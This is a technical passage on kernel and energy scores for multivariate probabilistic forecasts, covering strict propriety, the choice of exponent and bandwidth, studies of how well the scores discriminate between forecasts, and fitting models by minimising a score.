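where the score uses h = −k. The Gaussian kernel score uses h = 1 − k, but the added constant cancels because the weights in P − Q add to zero.

For any fixed point z, a distance h also defines a positive definite kernel, k(x, y) = h(x, z) + h(y, z) − h(x, y). The first two terms cancel in the same way, so the squared MMD for this k is again twice the excess. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2013) showed that energy distances are MMDs with kernels of this type. Some authors put a factor of ½ in front of k, which makes the squared MMD equal to the excess.

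### What strictness adds

A score that is proper but not strictly proper can give a wrong forecast the same expected score as the true distribution. When this happens, average scores cannot reliably distinguish the two forecasts, however much data is available, and fitting a model by minimising the score may produce either one.

A tie means that P and Q have the same average vector under the embedding. A kernel score is therefore strictly proper if and only if different distributions always have different average vectors, in which case the embedding is called injective. A bounded kernel k with this property is called characteristic. Steinwart and Ziegel describe their proof of the equivalence as "rather trivial", but the result lets forecasters use the many kernels that machine-learning researchers had already shown to be characteristic.

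A kernel can easily fail to be characteristic. With k(x, y) = (1 + xy)² for a single quantity, the average vector contains only the mean of X and the mean of X², so the kernel cannot distinguish two distributions that agree on both.

### The failure at β = 2

Squared Euclidean distance is an even simpler failure. With h(x, y) = ‖x − y‖², the vector ψ(x) is x itself, so the average vector is the mean of the distribution, and

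d(P, Q) = ‖m_P − m_Q‖²,

where m_P and m_Q are the two means. The score for a single outcome is ‖m_P − y‖², the squared error of the forecast's mean. A forecaster who puts all her probability on the correct mean does just as well as one who states the true distribution.

An example shows what the exponent changes. Let P put probability ½ on each of −1 and 1. Let Q put ¼ on each of −√2 and √2, and ½ on 0. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that Q is true and take β = 1. The three expected distances are:

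- between a draw from P and a draw from Q, ½ + ½√2 = 1.207
- between two draws from P, 1
- between two draws from Q, ¾√2 = 1.061

The excess is therefore 1.207 − 0.5 − 0.530 = 0.177. Integrating the squared difference between the CDFs gives the same value, since F_P and F_Q differ by ¼ everywhere between −√2 and √2, and 2√2 × 1/16 = 0.177.

The forecaster who states P has an expected score of 0.707, a third more than the 0.530 of a perfect forecaster. The same calculation for other exponents gives:

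| Exponent β | Excess of P | Score of a perfect forecaster | Excess as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.402 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.530 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 0.080 | 0.718 | 11% |
| 1.9 | 0.014 | 0.934 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The energy score is strictly proper at both β = 1 and β = 1.9, but the penalty for this error almost disappears at β = 1.9. Strict propriety does not determine how large an error must be to be detectable with limited data.

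### The same excess, frequency by frequency

It remains to show that ‖x − y‖^β is conditionally negative definite for several quantities at once, and that it leaves no ties when β is below 2. Both follow from writing the distance as a sum of waves. For 0 < β < 2,

‖x‖^β = C ∫ (1 − cos(u·x)) / ‖u‖^(d+β) du,

where d on its own is the number of quantities, the integral runs over all vectors u of that length, and C is a positive constant that depends on d and β. *Detecting independence of random vectors* (2017) uses this identity to connect a weighting of frequencies with the distances between observations.

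The characteristic function of P is f_P(u) = E exp(iu·X). For each frequency u it records the average of cos(u·X) and the average of sin(u·X). Every distribution has a characteristic function, and no two distributions share one. To find the excess, insert the wave formula for h(x, y) = ‖x − y‖^β into −½∬h d(P − Q)d(P − Q). The constant 1 in the formula contributes nothing, because the weights add to zero. The cosine becomes |f_P(u) − f_Q(u)|², so

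d(P, Q) = ½C ∫ |f_P(u) − f_Q(u)|² / ‖u‖^(d+β) du.

The integrand is never negative, so neither is the excess. If the excess is zero, f_P and f_Q must agree at almost every u, because the weight ‖u‖^−(d+β) is positive at every frequency. Characteristic functions are continuous, so f_P and f_Q then agree everywhere and P = Q. With β = 1, the factor ½C is 1/(2π) for forecasts of one quantity and 1/(4π) for forecasts of two.

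For the Gaussian kernel the weight is itself Gaussian:

d(P, Q) = ½E |f_P(U) − f_Q(U)|²,

where U is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/γ in every direction. The weight is proportional to exp(−γ²‖u‖²/2). It is positive at every frequency, so the Gaussian kernel score is strictly proper too and the Gaussian kernel is characteristic. But the weight falls off very quickly at high frequencies, much faster than the energy score's.

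In the example above, f_P(u) = cos u and f_Q(u) = ½ + ½cos(√2u). Their values are 0.878 and 0.880 at u = 0.5, but −1 and 0.37 at u = π. Because P and Q have equal means and variances, the two functions are nearly identical at low frequencies, so most of the excess comes from higher ones. The excess in the table shrinks as β approaches 2 because the energy score puts more of its weight on frequencies close to zero, where characteristic functions reflect little beyond the mean.

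The argument does not require a density, so the energy score is strictly proper for counts, categories coded as vectors, and mixtures of discrete and continuous quantities. Shen and colleagues rely on this to train one type of model on all of these outcomes.

### A score with gaps between its frequencies

The sum of the CRPSs for the separate quantities is also a kernel score, whose kernel is the city-block distance Σᵢ|xᵢ − yᵢ|. All of its weight lies on frequencies u with only one non-zero coordinate. Two distributions with the same marginal distributions have characteristic functions that agree at all of those frequencies, so they receive the same expected score.

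The wind forecasters A and B from the first section are such a pair. If B is right, A's excess under the sum of the two CRPSs is 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. Under the energy score with β = 1 it is 8 − 2.83 − 2.83 = 2.34 metres per second.

One can replace the Euclidean length in the energy score with ‖x‖_α = (Σᵢ|xᵢ|^α)^(1/α), raised to the power β. For α between 0 and 2, the resulting score is strictly proper when β is below α. When β = α, the kernel is Σᵢ|xᵢ − yᵢ|^α, a sum of separate kernels for each quantity. The score is then proper but not strictly proper for two or more quantities, as A and B show for α = 1. Waghmare and Ziegel mistakenly describe the score as strictly proper for β = α as well.

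### Conditions on the exponent and the tails

The weight also explains why β must lie strictly between 0 and 2. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, every kernel score that depends only on differences between outcomes has a divergence of the form

d(P, Q) = (m_P − m_Q)ᵀB(m_P − m_Q) + ∫ |f_P(u) − f_Q(u)|² dμ(u).

The matrix B penalises errors in the mean, and μ is a weighting of frequencies for which ∫ min(1, ‖u‖²) dμ(u) is finite. For the weight ‖u‖^−(d+β), this integral behaves near zero like ∫ r^(1−β) dr, which is finite only if β < 2. At high frequencies it behaves like ∫ r^(−1−β) dr, which is finite only if β > 0. At β = 2 there is no integral over frequencies, only the term for the mean.

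The other condition concerns extreme outcomes. The energy score is strictly proper among distributions with a finite β-th moment, E‖X‖^β. For a general kernel h that is zero at identical points, *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* gives the corresponding condition for propriety, that E h(X, x₀) is finite for some fixed point x₀.

Without the moment condition the score remains proper, but other forecasts can tie with the true distribution, as Gneiting and Raftery noted in their first version. For example, if outcomes follow a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are too heavy for it to have a mean, every forecast has an infinite expected CRPS, including the true one. With the smaller exponent β = ½, the true forecast has a finite expected score and the score is again strictly proper, provided that all the forecasts under comparison also have a finite moment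 of order ½. Bounded kernels such as the Gaussian need no such condition because their expectations are finite for every distribution.

### What a small excess means

Strictness guarantees that the excess of a wrong forecast is positive, but the excess may be small. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Steinwart and Ziegel prove that when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the MMD of a characteristic kernel cannot reliably distinguish distributions that are far apart in total variation.

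Suppose the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, and a forecaster gives probability 1/10 to each of 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95. The total variation distance between the forecast and the true distribution is 1, the largest possible value, because the forecaster is certain that the outcome will be one of ten numbers and it almost surely won't be. Yet the excess CRPS is only 1/1200, or about 0.0008, while a perfect forecaster has an expected score of about 0.167.

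For most purposes this tolerance is an advantage. Ten evenly spaced points summarise the uniform distribution well, and an ensemble could never score well if the score penalised discreteness, as the logarithmic score does. But some errors that matter to a user may also raise the score only slightly.

### Scores that are proper but not strictly proper

Many forecasters also use scores that compare only certain features of the distribution. Philip Dawid and Paola Sebastiani proposed a family of these in 1999, and the best-known member is now called the Dawid–Sebastiani score:

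log det Σ_P + (y − m_P)ᵀ Σ_P⁻¹ (y − m_P),

where m_P and Σ_P are the mean vector and covariance matrix of the forecast. Apart from constants, it is the logarithmic score of a normal distribution with that mean and covariance. It is proper for forecasts of any shape, but all forecasts with the same mean and covariance tie. In the example with two and three possible values, P and Q both receive the penalty y², whatever the outcome. The score also requires an invertible covariance matrix, and the sample covariance of an ensemble is never invertible if there are no more members than quantities.

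Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015 to test whether a forecast captures the dependence between quantities:

Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)².

The weights wᵢⱼ are non-negative and p is a positive exponent. The score compares the observed difference between each pair of quantities with the difference expected under the forecast. If the wind speed is 4 metres per second at both sites, p = 1 and the pair's total weight is 1, then A's penalty is 0 and B's is 8² = 64. But a third forecaster who was certain of 30 metres per second at both sites would also get 0. Adding the same amount to every quantity leaves the differences unchanged, so the variogram score does not penalise a forecast for being too high by the same amount everywhere.

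The variogram score is a kernel score whose kernel is a weighted sum of squared differences between |xᵢ − xⱼ|^p and |yᵢ − yⱼ|^p. It amounts to the β = 2 score applied to these powers of the pairwise differences instead of the original quantities. Like the β = 2 score, it is not strict, because it depends on the forecast only through the means of the quantities it is applied to.

A score of this kind can still be worth computing alongside a strictly proper one, particularly if it measures the feature users care about. Using it alone is risky because a forecaster can then neglect everything else without worsening the expected score.

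### What sets kernel scores and energy scores apart

The excess of a kernel score is symmetric, so stating P when Q is true raises the expected score above its minimum by as much as stating Q when P is true. If the score is strictly proper, the square root of the excess is a metric. Most other proper scores lack this symmetry. For example, the Dawid–Sebastiani score for a single quantity is asymmetric even when the two distributions have the same mean. Stating a variance of 4 when the truth is 1 gives an excess of log 4 + ¼ − 1 = 0.64, whereas stating 1 when the truth is 4 gives 4 − 1 − log 4 = 1.61.

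Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, kernel scores are the only proper scores with a symmetric divergence, apart from added terms that depend only on the outcome. The reason can be seen in the binary case, where the entropy (the expected score of a perfect forecaster) is a function of one probability. For the divergence to be symmetric, the change in entropy between any two probabilities must equal the distance between them times the average of the entropy's slopes at those two points. Only quadratic functions have this property, and they give the Brier score or a multiple of it. For general distributions, the same reasoning leads to an entropy of the form ½E h(X, X′), which is the entropy of a kernel score.

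One condition is that forecasters may put all their probability on a single point. The quadratic score for densities, ∫ p(x)² dx − 2p(y), violates this condition because such a forecast has no density. Its divergence, ∫ (p(x) − q(x))² dx, is symmetric, but the score is not a kernel score because it weights all frequencies equally, which makes ∫ min(1, ‖u‖²) dμ(u) infinite.

Among kernel scores, three further requirements single out the energy scores:

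- Translation invariance: adding the same vector to the forecast and the outcome leaves the score unchanged.
- Rotation invariance: so does rotating both, for example by measuring wind along different compass directions.
- Homogeneity: multiplying the forecast and the outcome by a positive number c multiplies the score by a fixed power of c.

Suppose that the divergence is an integral of |f_P(u) − f_Q(u)|² with a continuous positive weight w(u), that rotating the outcomes leaves it unchanged, and that multiplying them by c > 0 multiplies it by c^β. A change of variable then shows that w(ru) = r^−(d+β) w(u) for every r > 0. By rotation invariance, w takes the same value at all vectors of length 1, so w(u) must be a constant times ‖u‖^−(d+β), which is the energy score's weight. Székely and Rizzo gave an early version of this argument for β = 1.

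Waghmare and Ziegel removed the assumption of a continuous positive weight and showed that the energy scores are the only kernel scores with all three properties, up to a constant factor. For a single quantity, the CRPS is the only translation-invariant kernel score that is homogeneous of degree 1. Their theorem also allows degree 2, but the score then reduces to the squared error of the mean, which is not strictly proper.

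Because the energy score is homogeneous, changing units from metres per second to knots multiplies every forecaster's score by the same factor and does not affect their ranking. The Gaussian kernel score is translation- and rotation-invariant but not homogeneous, so the same change of units can alter the ranking unless the bandwidth γ is rescaled accordingly.

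## Choosing the kernel and its scale, and checking what the score can detect

Strictly proper kernel scores can rank wrong forecasts differently, and some need far more data than others to detect the same error. The user has to choose an exponent for the energy score or another kernel, a bandwidth if the kernel has one, and the units of each quantity.

One example shows the effect of most of these choices. Suppose the wind speeds at two sites have a joint normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second at each site and a correlation of 0.8. The "independent" forecaster gives the right distribution for each site but treats the sites as independent. The "shifted" forecaster has the right correlation but puts both means 0.5 metres per second too high.

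### The exponent β

Most applications of the energy score use β = 1, but *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (Ziel and Berk, 2019) recommends smaller exponents for heavy-tailed data.

Exponents close to 2 leave the score sensitive to little except the mean, as shown above. Exponents close to 0 also work poorly, because ‖x − y‖^β approaches 1 for any two different points as β approaches 0, so all continuous forecasts get nearly the same score. Suppose two standard normal quantities are always equal, and a forecaster describes each correctly but treats them as independent. Her expected score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by 2.5% at β = 0.1, by 7.4% at both β = 0.5 and β = 1, and by 4.2% at β = 1.5, so moving away from β = 1 does not help detect this error.

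### The Gaussian kernel and its bandwidth

The Gaussian kernel treats all distances much larger than its bandwidth γ as nearly equal. This also limits the influence of outliers. For a distance r much smaller than γ, the kernel has the expansion

1 − exp(−r²/2γ²) = r²/(2γ²) − r⁴/(8γ⁴) + …

If γ is very large, the first term dominates. As at β = 2, the score then depends almost entirely on the squared error of the forecast's mean m_P, and it is approximately

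‖m_P − y‖²/(2γ²).

Errors in the covariance matrix appear only in the second term. If the forecast has the right mean and its covariance matrix is wrong by Δ, the excess expected score is approximately

[(tr Δ)² + 2‖Δ‖²]/(8γ⁴),

where tr Δ is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖Δ‖² is the sum of all squared entries. Doubling a large γ therefore divides the penalty for a wrong mean by 4 and the penalty for a wrong covariance by 16.

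The table gives the excess for the two wind forecasters as a percentage of a perfect forecaster's expected score.

| Score | Independent forecaster | Shifted forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, γ = 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Gaussian kernel, γ = 0.5 | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| Gaussian kernel, γ = 1 | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Gaussian kernel, γ = 2 | 4.2% | 14.5% |
| Gaussian kernel, γ = 5 | 1.1% | 22% |
| Gaussian kernel, γ = 20 | 0.08% | 25% |
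| Energy score, β = 1 | 2.9% | 11.6% |

A common rule sets γ to the median distance between pairs of observations. Here that distance is about 1.5 metres per second, within the range where the score responds to both errors. The rule is only a starting point, since an error that matters to the user may occur on a much finer scale than the median distance.

γ should be determined from past observations and be the same for every forecaster. If γ depends on a forecaster's own ensemble, she controls the kernel and the score is no longer proper. For example, suppose γ equals the forecast's standard deviation and the outcome is standard normal. The true forecast then has an expected score of 0.211, but a forecaster can lower hers towards 0.082 by stating an ever wider normal distribution.

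### Units and weights

Changing units by the same factor for every component never alters the energy score's ranking of forecasters, but it can alter the Gaussian kernel score's ranking unless γ is rescaled too. In the wind example with γ = 1 metre per second, the independent forecaster has an excess of 0.0178 and the shifted forecaster 0.0208. Converting to knots multiplies all speeds by 1.94. If γ stays at 1, the excesses become 0.0161 and 0.0103, which reverses the ranking. Setting γ to 1.94 knots restores the original scores.

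When quantities have different units, the choice of units affects how much each one counts in both scores. If two points differ by 3 degrees in temperature and 400 pascals in pressure, the distance between them is 400.01, so the temperature hardly counts. In hectopascals, the pressure difference is 4 and the distance is 5, so both differences matter. The usual remedy is to divide each quantity by a fixed scale, such as its standard deviation in past observations. A user who cares more about one quantity can give it a larger weight. The score remains strictly proper as long as all the weights are positive and do not depend on the forecast.

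One can also multiply forecasts and outcomes by a fixed matrix that makes past observations uncorrelated, with variance 1 in every direction. In the wind example, this stretches the direction in which the two sites differ and raises the independent forecaster's excess energy score from 2.9% to 9.8%. But the score then depends on an estimated covariance matrix, and with many quantities and few past observations, the transformation may mostly magnify noise.

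### When uncertain cases dominate the average

Even for a single quantity with a fixed unit, some occasions can count far more than others. David Bolin and Jonas Wallin, in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, consider two normal outcomes with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. If the forecaster states the right mean but a standard deviation r times the true value σ, her excess CRPS is

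σ[√(2(1 + r²)) − r − 1]/√π.

The excess is proportional to σ, so doubling the standard deviation worsens the score by 0.009 for the first outcome and 0.092 for the second. A forecaster who doubles it for the first outcome has the same average score as one who overstates it by 27% for the second. If two models are compared on such data, the one that does better on the uncertain cases will probably have the better average score, even if it is much worse on the others.

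Bolin and Wallin call a score locally scale invariant if small errors in the forecast's location or spread, proportional to σ, lead to an excess expected score that does not depend on σ. The logarithmic score meets this condition, but the CRPS does not, because its excess grows like σ. For the version with exponent β the excess grows like σ^β, so a smaller exponent reduces the dependence on σ without removing it.

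Their remedy for ensembles is the scaled CRPS. With lower scores better, it is

E|X − y|/E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|.

The first term measures the error relative to the forecast's own spread, and the second keeps a forecaster from gaining by exaggerating that spread. If a is E|X − X′| and b is the same quantity under the true distribution, then E|X − Y| is at least (a + b)/2, because the excess CRPS is never negative. The expected scaled CRPS is therefore at least ½ + b/(2a) + ½ log a. This bound is lowest at a = b, where it equals the expected score of the true forecast, so the score is proper. In the example, doubling the standard deviation now raises the expected score by 0.137 for either outcome. A change of units adds the same constant to every score, so it does not affect the ranking. The same construction works for several quantities if Euclidean distance replaces the absolute difference.

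Bolin and Wallin fitted a regression model to daily pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm. Removing about 20 of the segments with the highest expected counts halved the average CRPS but changed the average scaled CRPS much less. In 500 simulated series of 600 observations with changing volatility, they chose the correct model about as often with the scaled CRPS as with the logarithmic score, and considerably less often with the ordinary CRPS.

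Scale dependence is sometimes what the user wants. Bolin and Wallin note that for counts of disease cases by county, a scale-invariant score removes the weighting by population and gives people in small counties more influence. The scaled CRPS cannot be used to grade a single-valued forecast, because the spread is zero. The same problem arises when all members of an ensemble agree, for example when they all predict a dry day. Adding a small constant inside the logarithm and changing the first term to match avoids this, but the scores then depend on the constant.

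### How weakly the energy score responds to correlation

Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, raised the best-known objection to the energy score. They simulated 1,000 outcomes from a bivariate normal distribution. They then scored forecasts with errors in the mean, the variance or the correlation, using 1,000 draws from each forecast, and measured the percentage by which each error raised the average energy score above the true forecast's.

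Errors in correlation raised the score only slightly. When the true correlation was 0.8, stating 0.4 raised it by less than 2%, and stating zero or any other positive correlation raised it by less than 4%. They also derived exact values for the extreme case, in which two standard normal quantities are perfectly correlated. The true forecast then has an expected score of 0.798, and a forecast of independence has 0.857, which is 7.4% higher. As the number of quantities grows, this percentage difference rises towards a limit just under 15%.

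Pinson and Tastu describe these figures as upper bounds for errors in correlation, but that holds only if the forecast correlation does not have the wrong sign. Forecasting a correlation of −1 when the true correlation is 1 gives an expected score of 0.975, an increase of 22%. Pinson and Tastu also report that the score was about 50 times as sensitive to the mean as to the variance. That factor partly reflects the errors they chose, which ranged up to about 15 standard deviations for the mean.

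They worried that, in practice, sampling noise could hide such small differences. In an application to wind power with 645 quantities, they scored a year of hourly forecasts using only ten samples for each hour. The calculation took more than 12 hours on eight processor cores.

### Why percentages can mislead

Ziel and Berk repeated the experiment with 512 outcomes and 16,384 draws per forecast, and found the same small percentages. With a true correlation of −0.8 and a forecast of 0.3, the energy score rose by 5%, the variogram score by about 25% and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by about 175%. But they argue that a score's ability to detect an error depends on how large the difference between two forecasters' scores is compared with its variation from one occasion to the next, rather than on the percentage increase. The Diebold–Mariano statistic makes this comparison.

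On that measure, the three scores were much closer. With a true correlation of zero, Ziel and Berk looked for the forecast correlations at which the statistic reached about 4, well beyond the usual threshold of 1.96:

| Score | Negative correlations detected | Positive correlations detected |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Sebastiani | −0.4 or below | 0.4 or above |
| Energy, β = 1 | −0.5 or below | 0.4 or above |
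| Variogram | −0.5 or below | 0.6 or above |

The Dawid–Sebastiani score has an advantage here because the data are normal. The energy score was nearly as powerful without relying on that assumption.

Their argument is right about percentages, because adding a constant to a score changes every percentage without changing how forecasters compare. In the wind example, the variogram score with exponent 1 gives the independent forecaster an excess of 268%, against 5.9% for the Gaussian kernel score with γ = 1. Yet if the scores are exact, a test at the 5% level needs roughly 12 occasions with the variogram score and 14 with the Gaussian kernel score to detect her error 80% of the time.

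A small percentage excess can still be a warning when the scores come from samples. At γ = 20 the excess is only 0.08%, yet with exact scores about 80 occasions would be enough to detect the missing correlation. With 1,000-member ensembles, it would take more than 60,000, because the ensemble mean varies a little from sample to sample and the score at this bandwidth is far more sensitive to that variation than to the missing correlation. At γ = 1, sampling noise from ensembles of the same size raises the requirement only slightly, to fewer than 20 occasions.

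### The energy and variogram scores side by side

Ziel and Berk also compared the two scores on forecast errors adjusted to cause the same expected loss of log-likelihood. They adapted a design by Scheuerer and Hamill, who proposed the variogram score partly because the energy score responds weakly to correlation. The true distribution was bivariate normal with correlation 0.71. The wrong forecasts had a shifted mean, a variance that was too small or too large, or a correlation of 0 or 0.89. Each of 64 repetitions used 256 outcomes and 8,192 draws per forecast.

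The energy score detected every error, with average Diebold–Mariano statistics between about 3 and 8. The variogram score had averages of 3 to 9 for errors in variance and correlation, but it missed an equal shift in both means, as expected from its formula. The Dawid–Sebastiani score had averages of about 5 to 9.

A second experiment used a non-normal distribution, in which three quantities were independent and standard normal except that one of them, chosen at random each time, was 5 higher. This could represent a household that takes one shower every morning at an unpredictable hour. One wrong forecast gave each hour an independent one-in-three chance of a shower, so it had the right distribution for every hour but could predict no showers or three. Another was a normal distribution with the correct means and covariances. With 32 outcomes, the energy score distinguished the true distribution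 from all seven wrong forecasts, with average statistics between about 4 and 14. The variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores each failed to do so for some of them.

These results required large ensembles. For three of the wrong forecasts, the energy score needed about 1,000 members to reach its full power, and for the two hardest even 16,384 may not have been enough. Weather ensembles often have about fifty members. When Ziel and Berk increased the number of quantities from three to nine, most of the statistics fell, but the energy score could still identify the true model with enough members.

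### Many quantities and few occasions

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, tested larger problems, with 16 to 4,096 quantities and up to 16,384 draws. They measured statistical power, the probability that the true forecast scores significantly better than a wrong one at the 5% level. For each of 19 types of error, they set the size of the error so that the logarithmic score had 80% power with 30 outcomes, then checked whether other scores could match that power.

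For errors in the mean, the energy score could match the logarithmic score with up to 32 quantities and at least 1,024 draws. With fewer draws than quantities, its power fell below 20%, and it would have needed about 300 outcomes to match the logarithmic score. Missing correlations were harder to detect. The energy score reached 50% power only with 16 quantities and at least 8,192 draws, and both the energy score and the variogram score would have needed hundreds or thousands of outcomes to match the logarithmic score. When a forecast had the right means and covariances but missed the skewness of the data, the energy score's power was close to 5%, the rate expected by chance.

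This sounds much worse than Ziel and Berk's results, but Marcotte and colleagues made the errors smaller as the number of quantities grew, because the logarithmic score can combine many small pieces of evidence. The missing correlation between each pair fell from 0.21 with 16 quantities to 0.0012 with 4,096. The benchmark therefore shows that the energy score is a poor substitute for the likelihood, but it does not show that the score misses large errors. With 16 quantities and a larger missing correlation, the energy, variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores all reached 100% power, though the energy score needed a stronger correlation than the other two.

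The weakness arises partly because distances between draws tend to vary relatively little in many dimensions. For d independent standard normal quantities, the squared distance between two draws has a mean of 2d and a relative standard deviation of √(2/d), which is 10% for d = 200. Over such a narrow range, the distance is almost a linear function of the squared distance, and so is a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is the median distance. A score based on squared distance depends only on the forecast's mean, so the energy score and the Gaussian kernel score depend on little else. Strong correlations between the quantities make the distances vary more, so the linear approximation becomes less accurate.

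Marcotte and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, a forecast of solar power with 9,864 quantities. They treated a fitted model as the truth, damaged its forecasts in three ways and calculated how much profit a power company would lose by relying on them. With 30 outcomes and 100 draws, the results were:

| Error in the forecast | Loss of profit | Power, average CRPS | Power, energy score | Power, variogram score |
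|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| All values multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.05 added to all values | 5.1% | 100% | 19% | 5% |

The energy score detected the missing correlations perfectly, even with far fewer draws than quantities, but it usually missed the error that cost the most. No general ranking of the scores would have shown this, so the scores are worth testing on the problem at hand.

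### A check by simulation

The solar study suggests a check that any user can carry out before comparing forecasters:

1. Choose a model that describes the data reasonably well and treat it as the truth.
2. Make a second version with the error that matters, such as missing correlations or a mean that is 5% too high.
3. Simulate n outcomes from the first version and draw an ensemble of m members from each version for every outcome. Use the values of n and m that the real comparison will have.
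4. Compute both average scores and note which version has the lower one. Repeat this a thousand times and count how often the true version wins.

If a score cannot detect an error, the true forecast scores better than the flawed one about half the time. Over n independent occasions, the true forecast has the better average score with a probability of about Φ(√n Δ/σ), where Δ is its average advantage per occasion, σ is the standard deviation of the score difference across occasions, and Φ is the standard normal CDF. In the wind example, with 1,000-member ensembles and 30 occasions, the Gaussian kernel score ranks the true forecast above the independent one almost always when γ = 1, but only 52% of the time when γ = 20.

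The user should also count how often the difference is statistically significant, since a slightly better score will not be enough in a real comparison. If successive outcomes depend on each other, the simulation should reproduce that dependence. The check can only show whether the score would detect the error if the model were true, so it is sensible to repeat it with a second model.

If the score fails this check, adding outcomes always helps. Adding ensemble members helps only up to a point, because it reduces sampling noise but not the variation in the outcomes. Marcotte and colleagues note that researchers typically use 7 evaluation windows from a popular electricity data set with 5,790 time points, so they could often use more outcomes.

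### Adding a more specific score

When more data are not available, a second score that is more sensitive to the error can help. The variogram score works well alongside the energy score because it responds strongly to dependence, while the energy score detects the shifts in the mean that the variogram score misses. Marcotte and colleagues found that one of the two generally did well where the other did badly, except when the forecast had too many or too few peaks.

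The energy and variogram scores can also be combined in a weighted sum. A weighted sum of proper scores is proper, and it is strictly proper if at least one score with a positive weight is (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation*). With an exponent of ½, the variogram score has the same unit as the energy score, which makes the sum easier to interpret. The user still has to choose the weights, and the sum can hide which error caused a bad result. Within the variogram score, pairs of sites that are far apart may add little except noise, so Scheuerer and Hamill suggest giving them less weight.

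One can also transform both the forecast and the outcome before scoring them. Pic and colleagues show that a proper score remains proper after this step, and that a strictly proper score remains strictly proper if the transformation never maps two different outcomes to the same value. The most useful transformations usually break that condition, because they reduce many quantities to a few. For example, one might score the total rainfall over a river basin for flood forecasts, or score the fraction of places above a temperature threshold for heat warnings.

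For the grid operator with two wind farms in the first section, the obvious choice is to score the sum of the two wind speeds. Forecaster A gives equal chances to sums of 8 and 24 metres per second, and forecaster B is certain of 16. If B is right, A has a CRPS of 4 and B has 0. But this score ignores how the sum is split between the sites, so a forecaster who is certain of 0 at one site and 16 at the other also gets a perfect score.

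One compromise is to apply the energy score to small groups of neighbouring sites and add the results. This keeps the number of dimensions low and focuses on the strongest dependence. Pic and colleagues point out that groups of one site give the sum of the CRPSs, while a single group of all sites gives the ordinary energy score. For group sizes in between, the sum does not account for dependence between sites that never share a group.

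Ziel and Berk proposed scoring the dependence separately from the distributions of the individual quantities, then multiplying the scores. The combined score was less powerful than the plain energy score in most of their tests. It also requires the true distribution of each quantity, which in practice users have to estimate from the ranks of the observations.

The conditional CRPS scores the forecast for one quantity, then the forecast for the next given the observed value of the first, and so on, and adds the results. For the two correlated wind speeds, the true forecast has an expected total of 0.90 and the independent forecast 1.13, which is 25% higher. The score is strictly proper because these successive conditional distributions determine the joint distribution. However, its value depends on the order of the quantities, and it requires conditional distributions that an ensemble doesn't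 provide. An ensemble of fifty may have no member whose first wind speed is close to the observed one, so the user would have to fit a model to the ensemble and would then be scoring that model as well.

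## Fitting a forecasting model by minimising the score

A forecaster usually has to estimate her model's parameters from past data. She can do this by choosing the values that give the lowest average proper score on those data. Kernel scores need only samples from the model, so the method also works for simulators and neural networks that have no usable density.

### Minimum-score estimation

Suppose that a model with parameters θ states the predictive distribution P_θ, and that y₁, …, y_n are past outcomes. The minimum-score estimate is the value of θ that minimises

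(1/n) Σᵢ S(P_θ, yᵢ).

Fitting a model by minimising the logarithmic score is maximum likelihood estimation. If the forecast depends on known conditions xᵢ, such as today's weather, each term compares yᵢ with the model's forecast for those conditions.

As n grows, the average score approaches its expected value, S(Q, Q) + d(P_θ, Q), where Q is the true distribution. The entropy S(Q, Q) does not depend on θ, so minimising the expected score also minimises the divergence d(P_θ, Q). If the model can produce Q and the score is strictly proper, only P_θ = Q attains the minimum.

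If no θ gives the true distribution, the best approximation depends on the score. Suppose the outcomes are −1 and 1 with equal probability and the model is a normal distribution. Maximum likelihood and minimising the CRPS both give a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 under maximum likelihood and 1/√(ln 2), or about 1.20, under the CRPS.

Even when the model is correct, minimising a score instead of maximising the likelihood gives somewhat less precise estimates. In large samples, maximum likelihood has the smallest variance that a well-behaved estimator can achieve. The efficiency of another estimator is that variance divided by its own. The table gives efficiencies for normal data with a standard deviation of 1. The last row is for two quantities that are in fact independent and whose means and variances are known.

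| Parameter | Energy score, β = 1 | Gaussian kernel score, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 95% | 84% |
| Standard deviation | 81% | 78% |
| Correlation | 81% | 70% |

An efficiency of 81% means that the estimate needs about 24% more observations to be as precise as maximum likelihood. The loss of efficiency is probably much larger for weak correlations among many quantities, judging by the benchmark of Marcotte and colleagues. However, an outlier usually shifts these estimates less than it shifts the maximum likelihood estimate.

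### Gradients through samples

Many modern forecasting models are networks g_θ that turn known conditions x and random noise ε into a possible outcome g_θ(x, ε). The training procedure is:

1. Take a past case (x, y), or a small batch of cases.
2. Draw independent noise ε₁, …, ε_m and compute the samples g_θ(x, ε₁), …, g_θ(x, ε_m).
3. Compute the fair score of these samples against y.
4. Holding the noise fixed, differentiate the score with respect to θ by applying the chain rule through each sample.
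5. Move θ a small step in the direction that lowers the score, and repeat with fresh noise.

With two samples g₁ and g₂ and β = 1, the fair energy score is

½‖g₁ − y‖ + ½‖g₂ − y‖ − ½‖g₁ − g₂‖.

The first two terms pull the samples towards the outcome, and the last pushes them apart.

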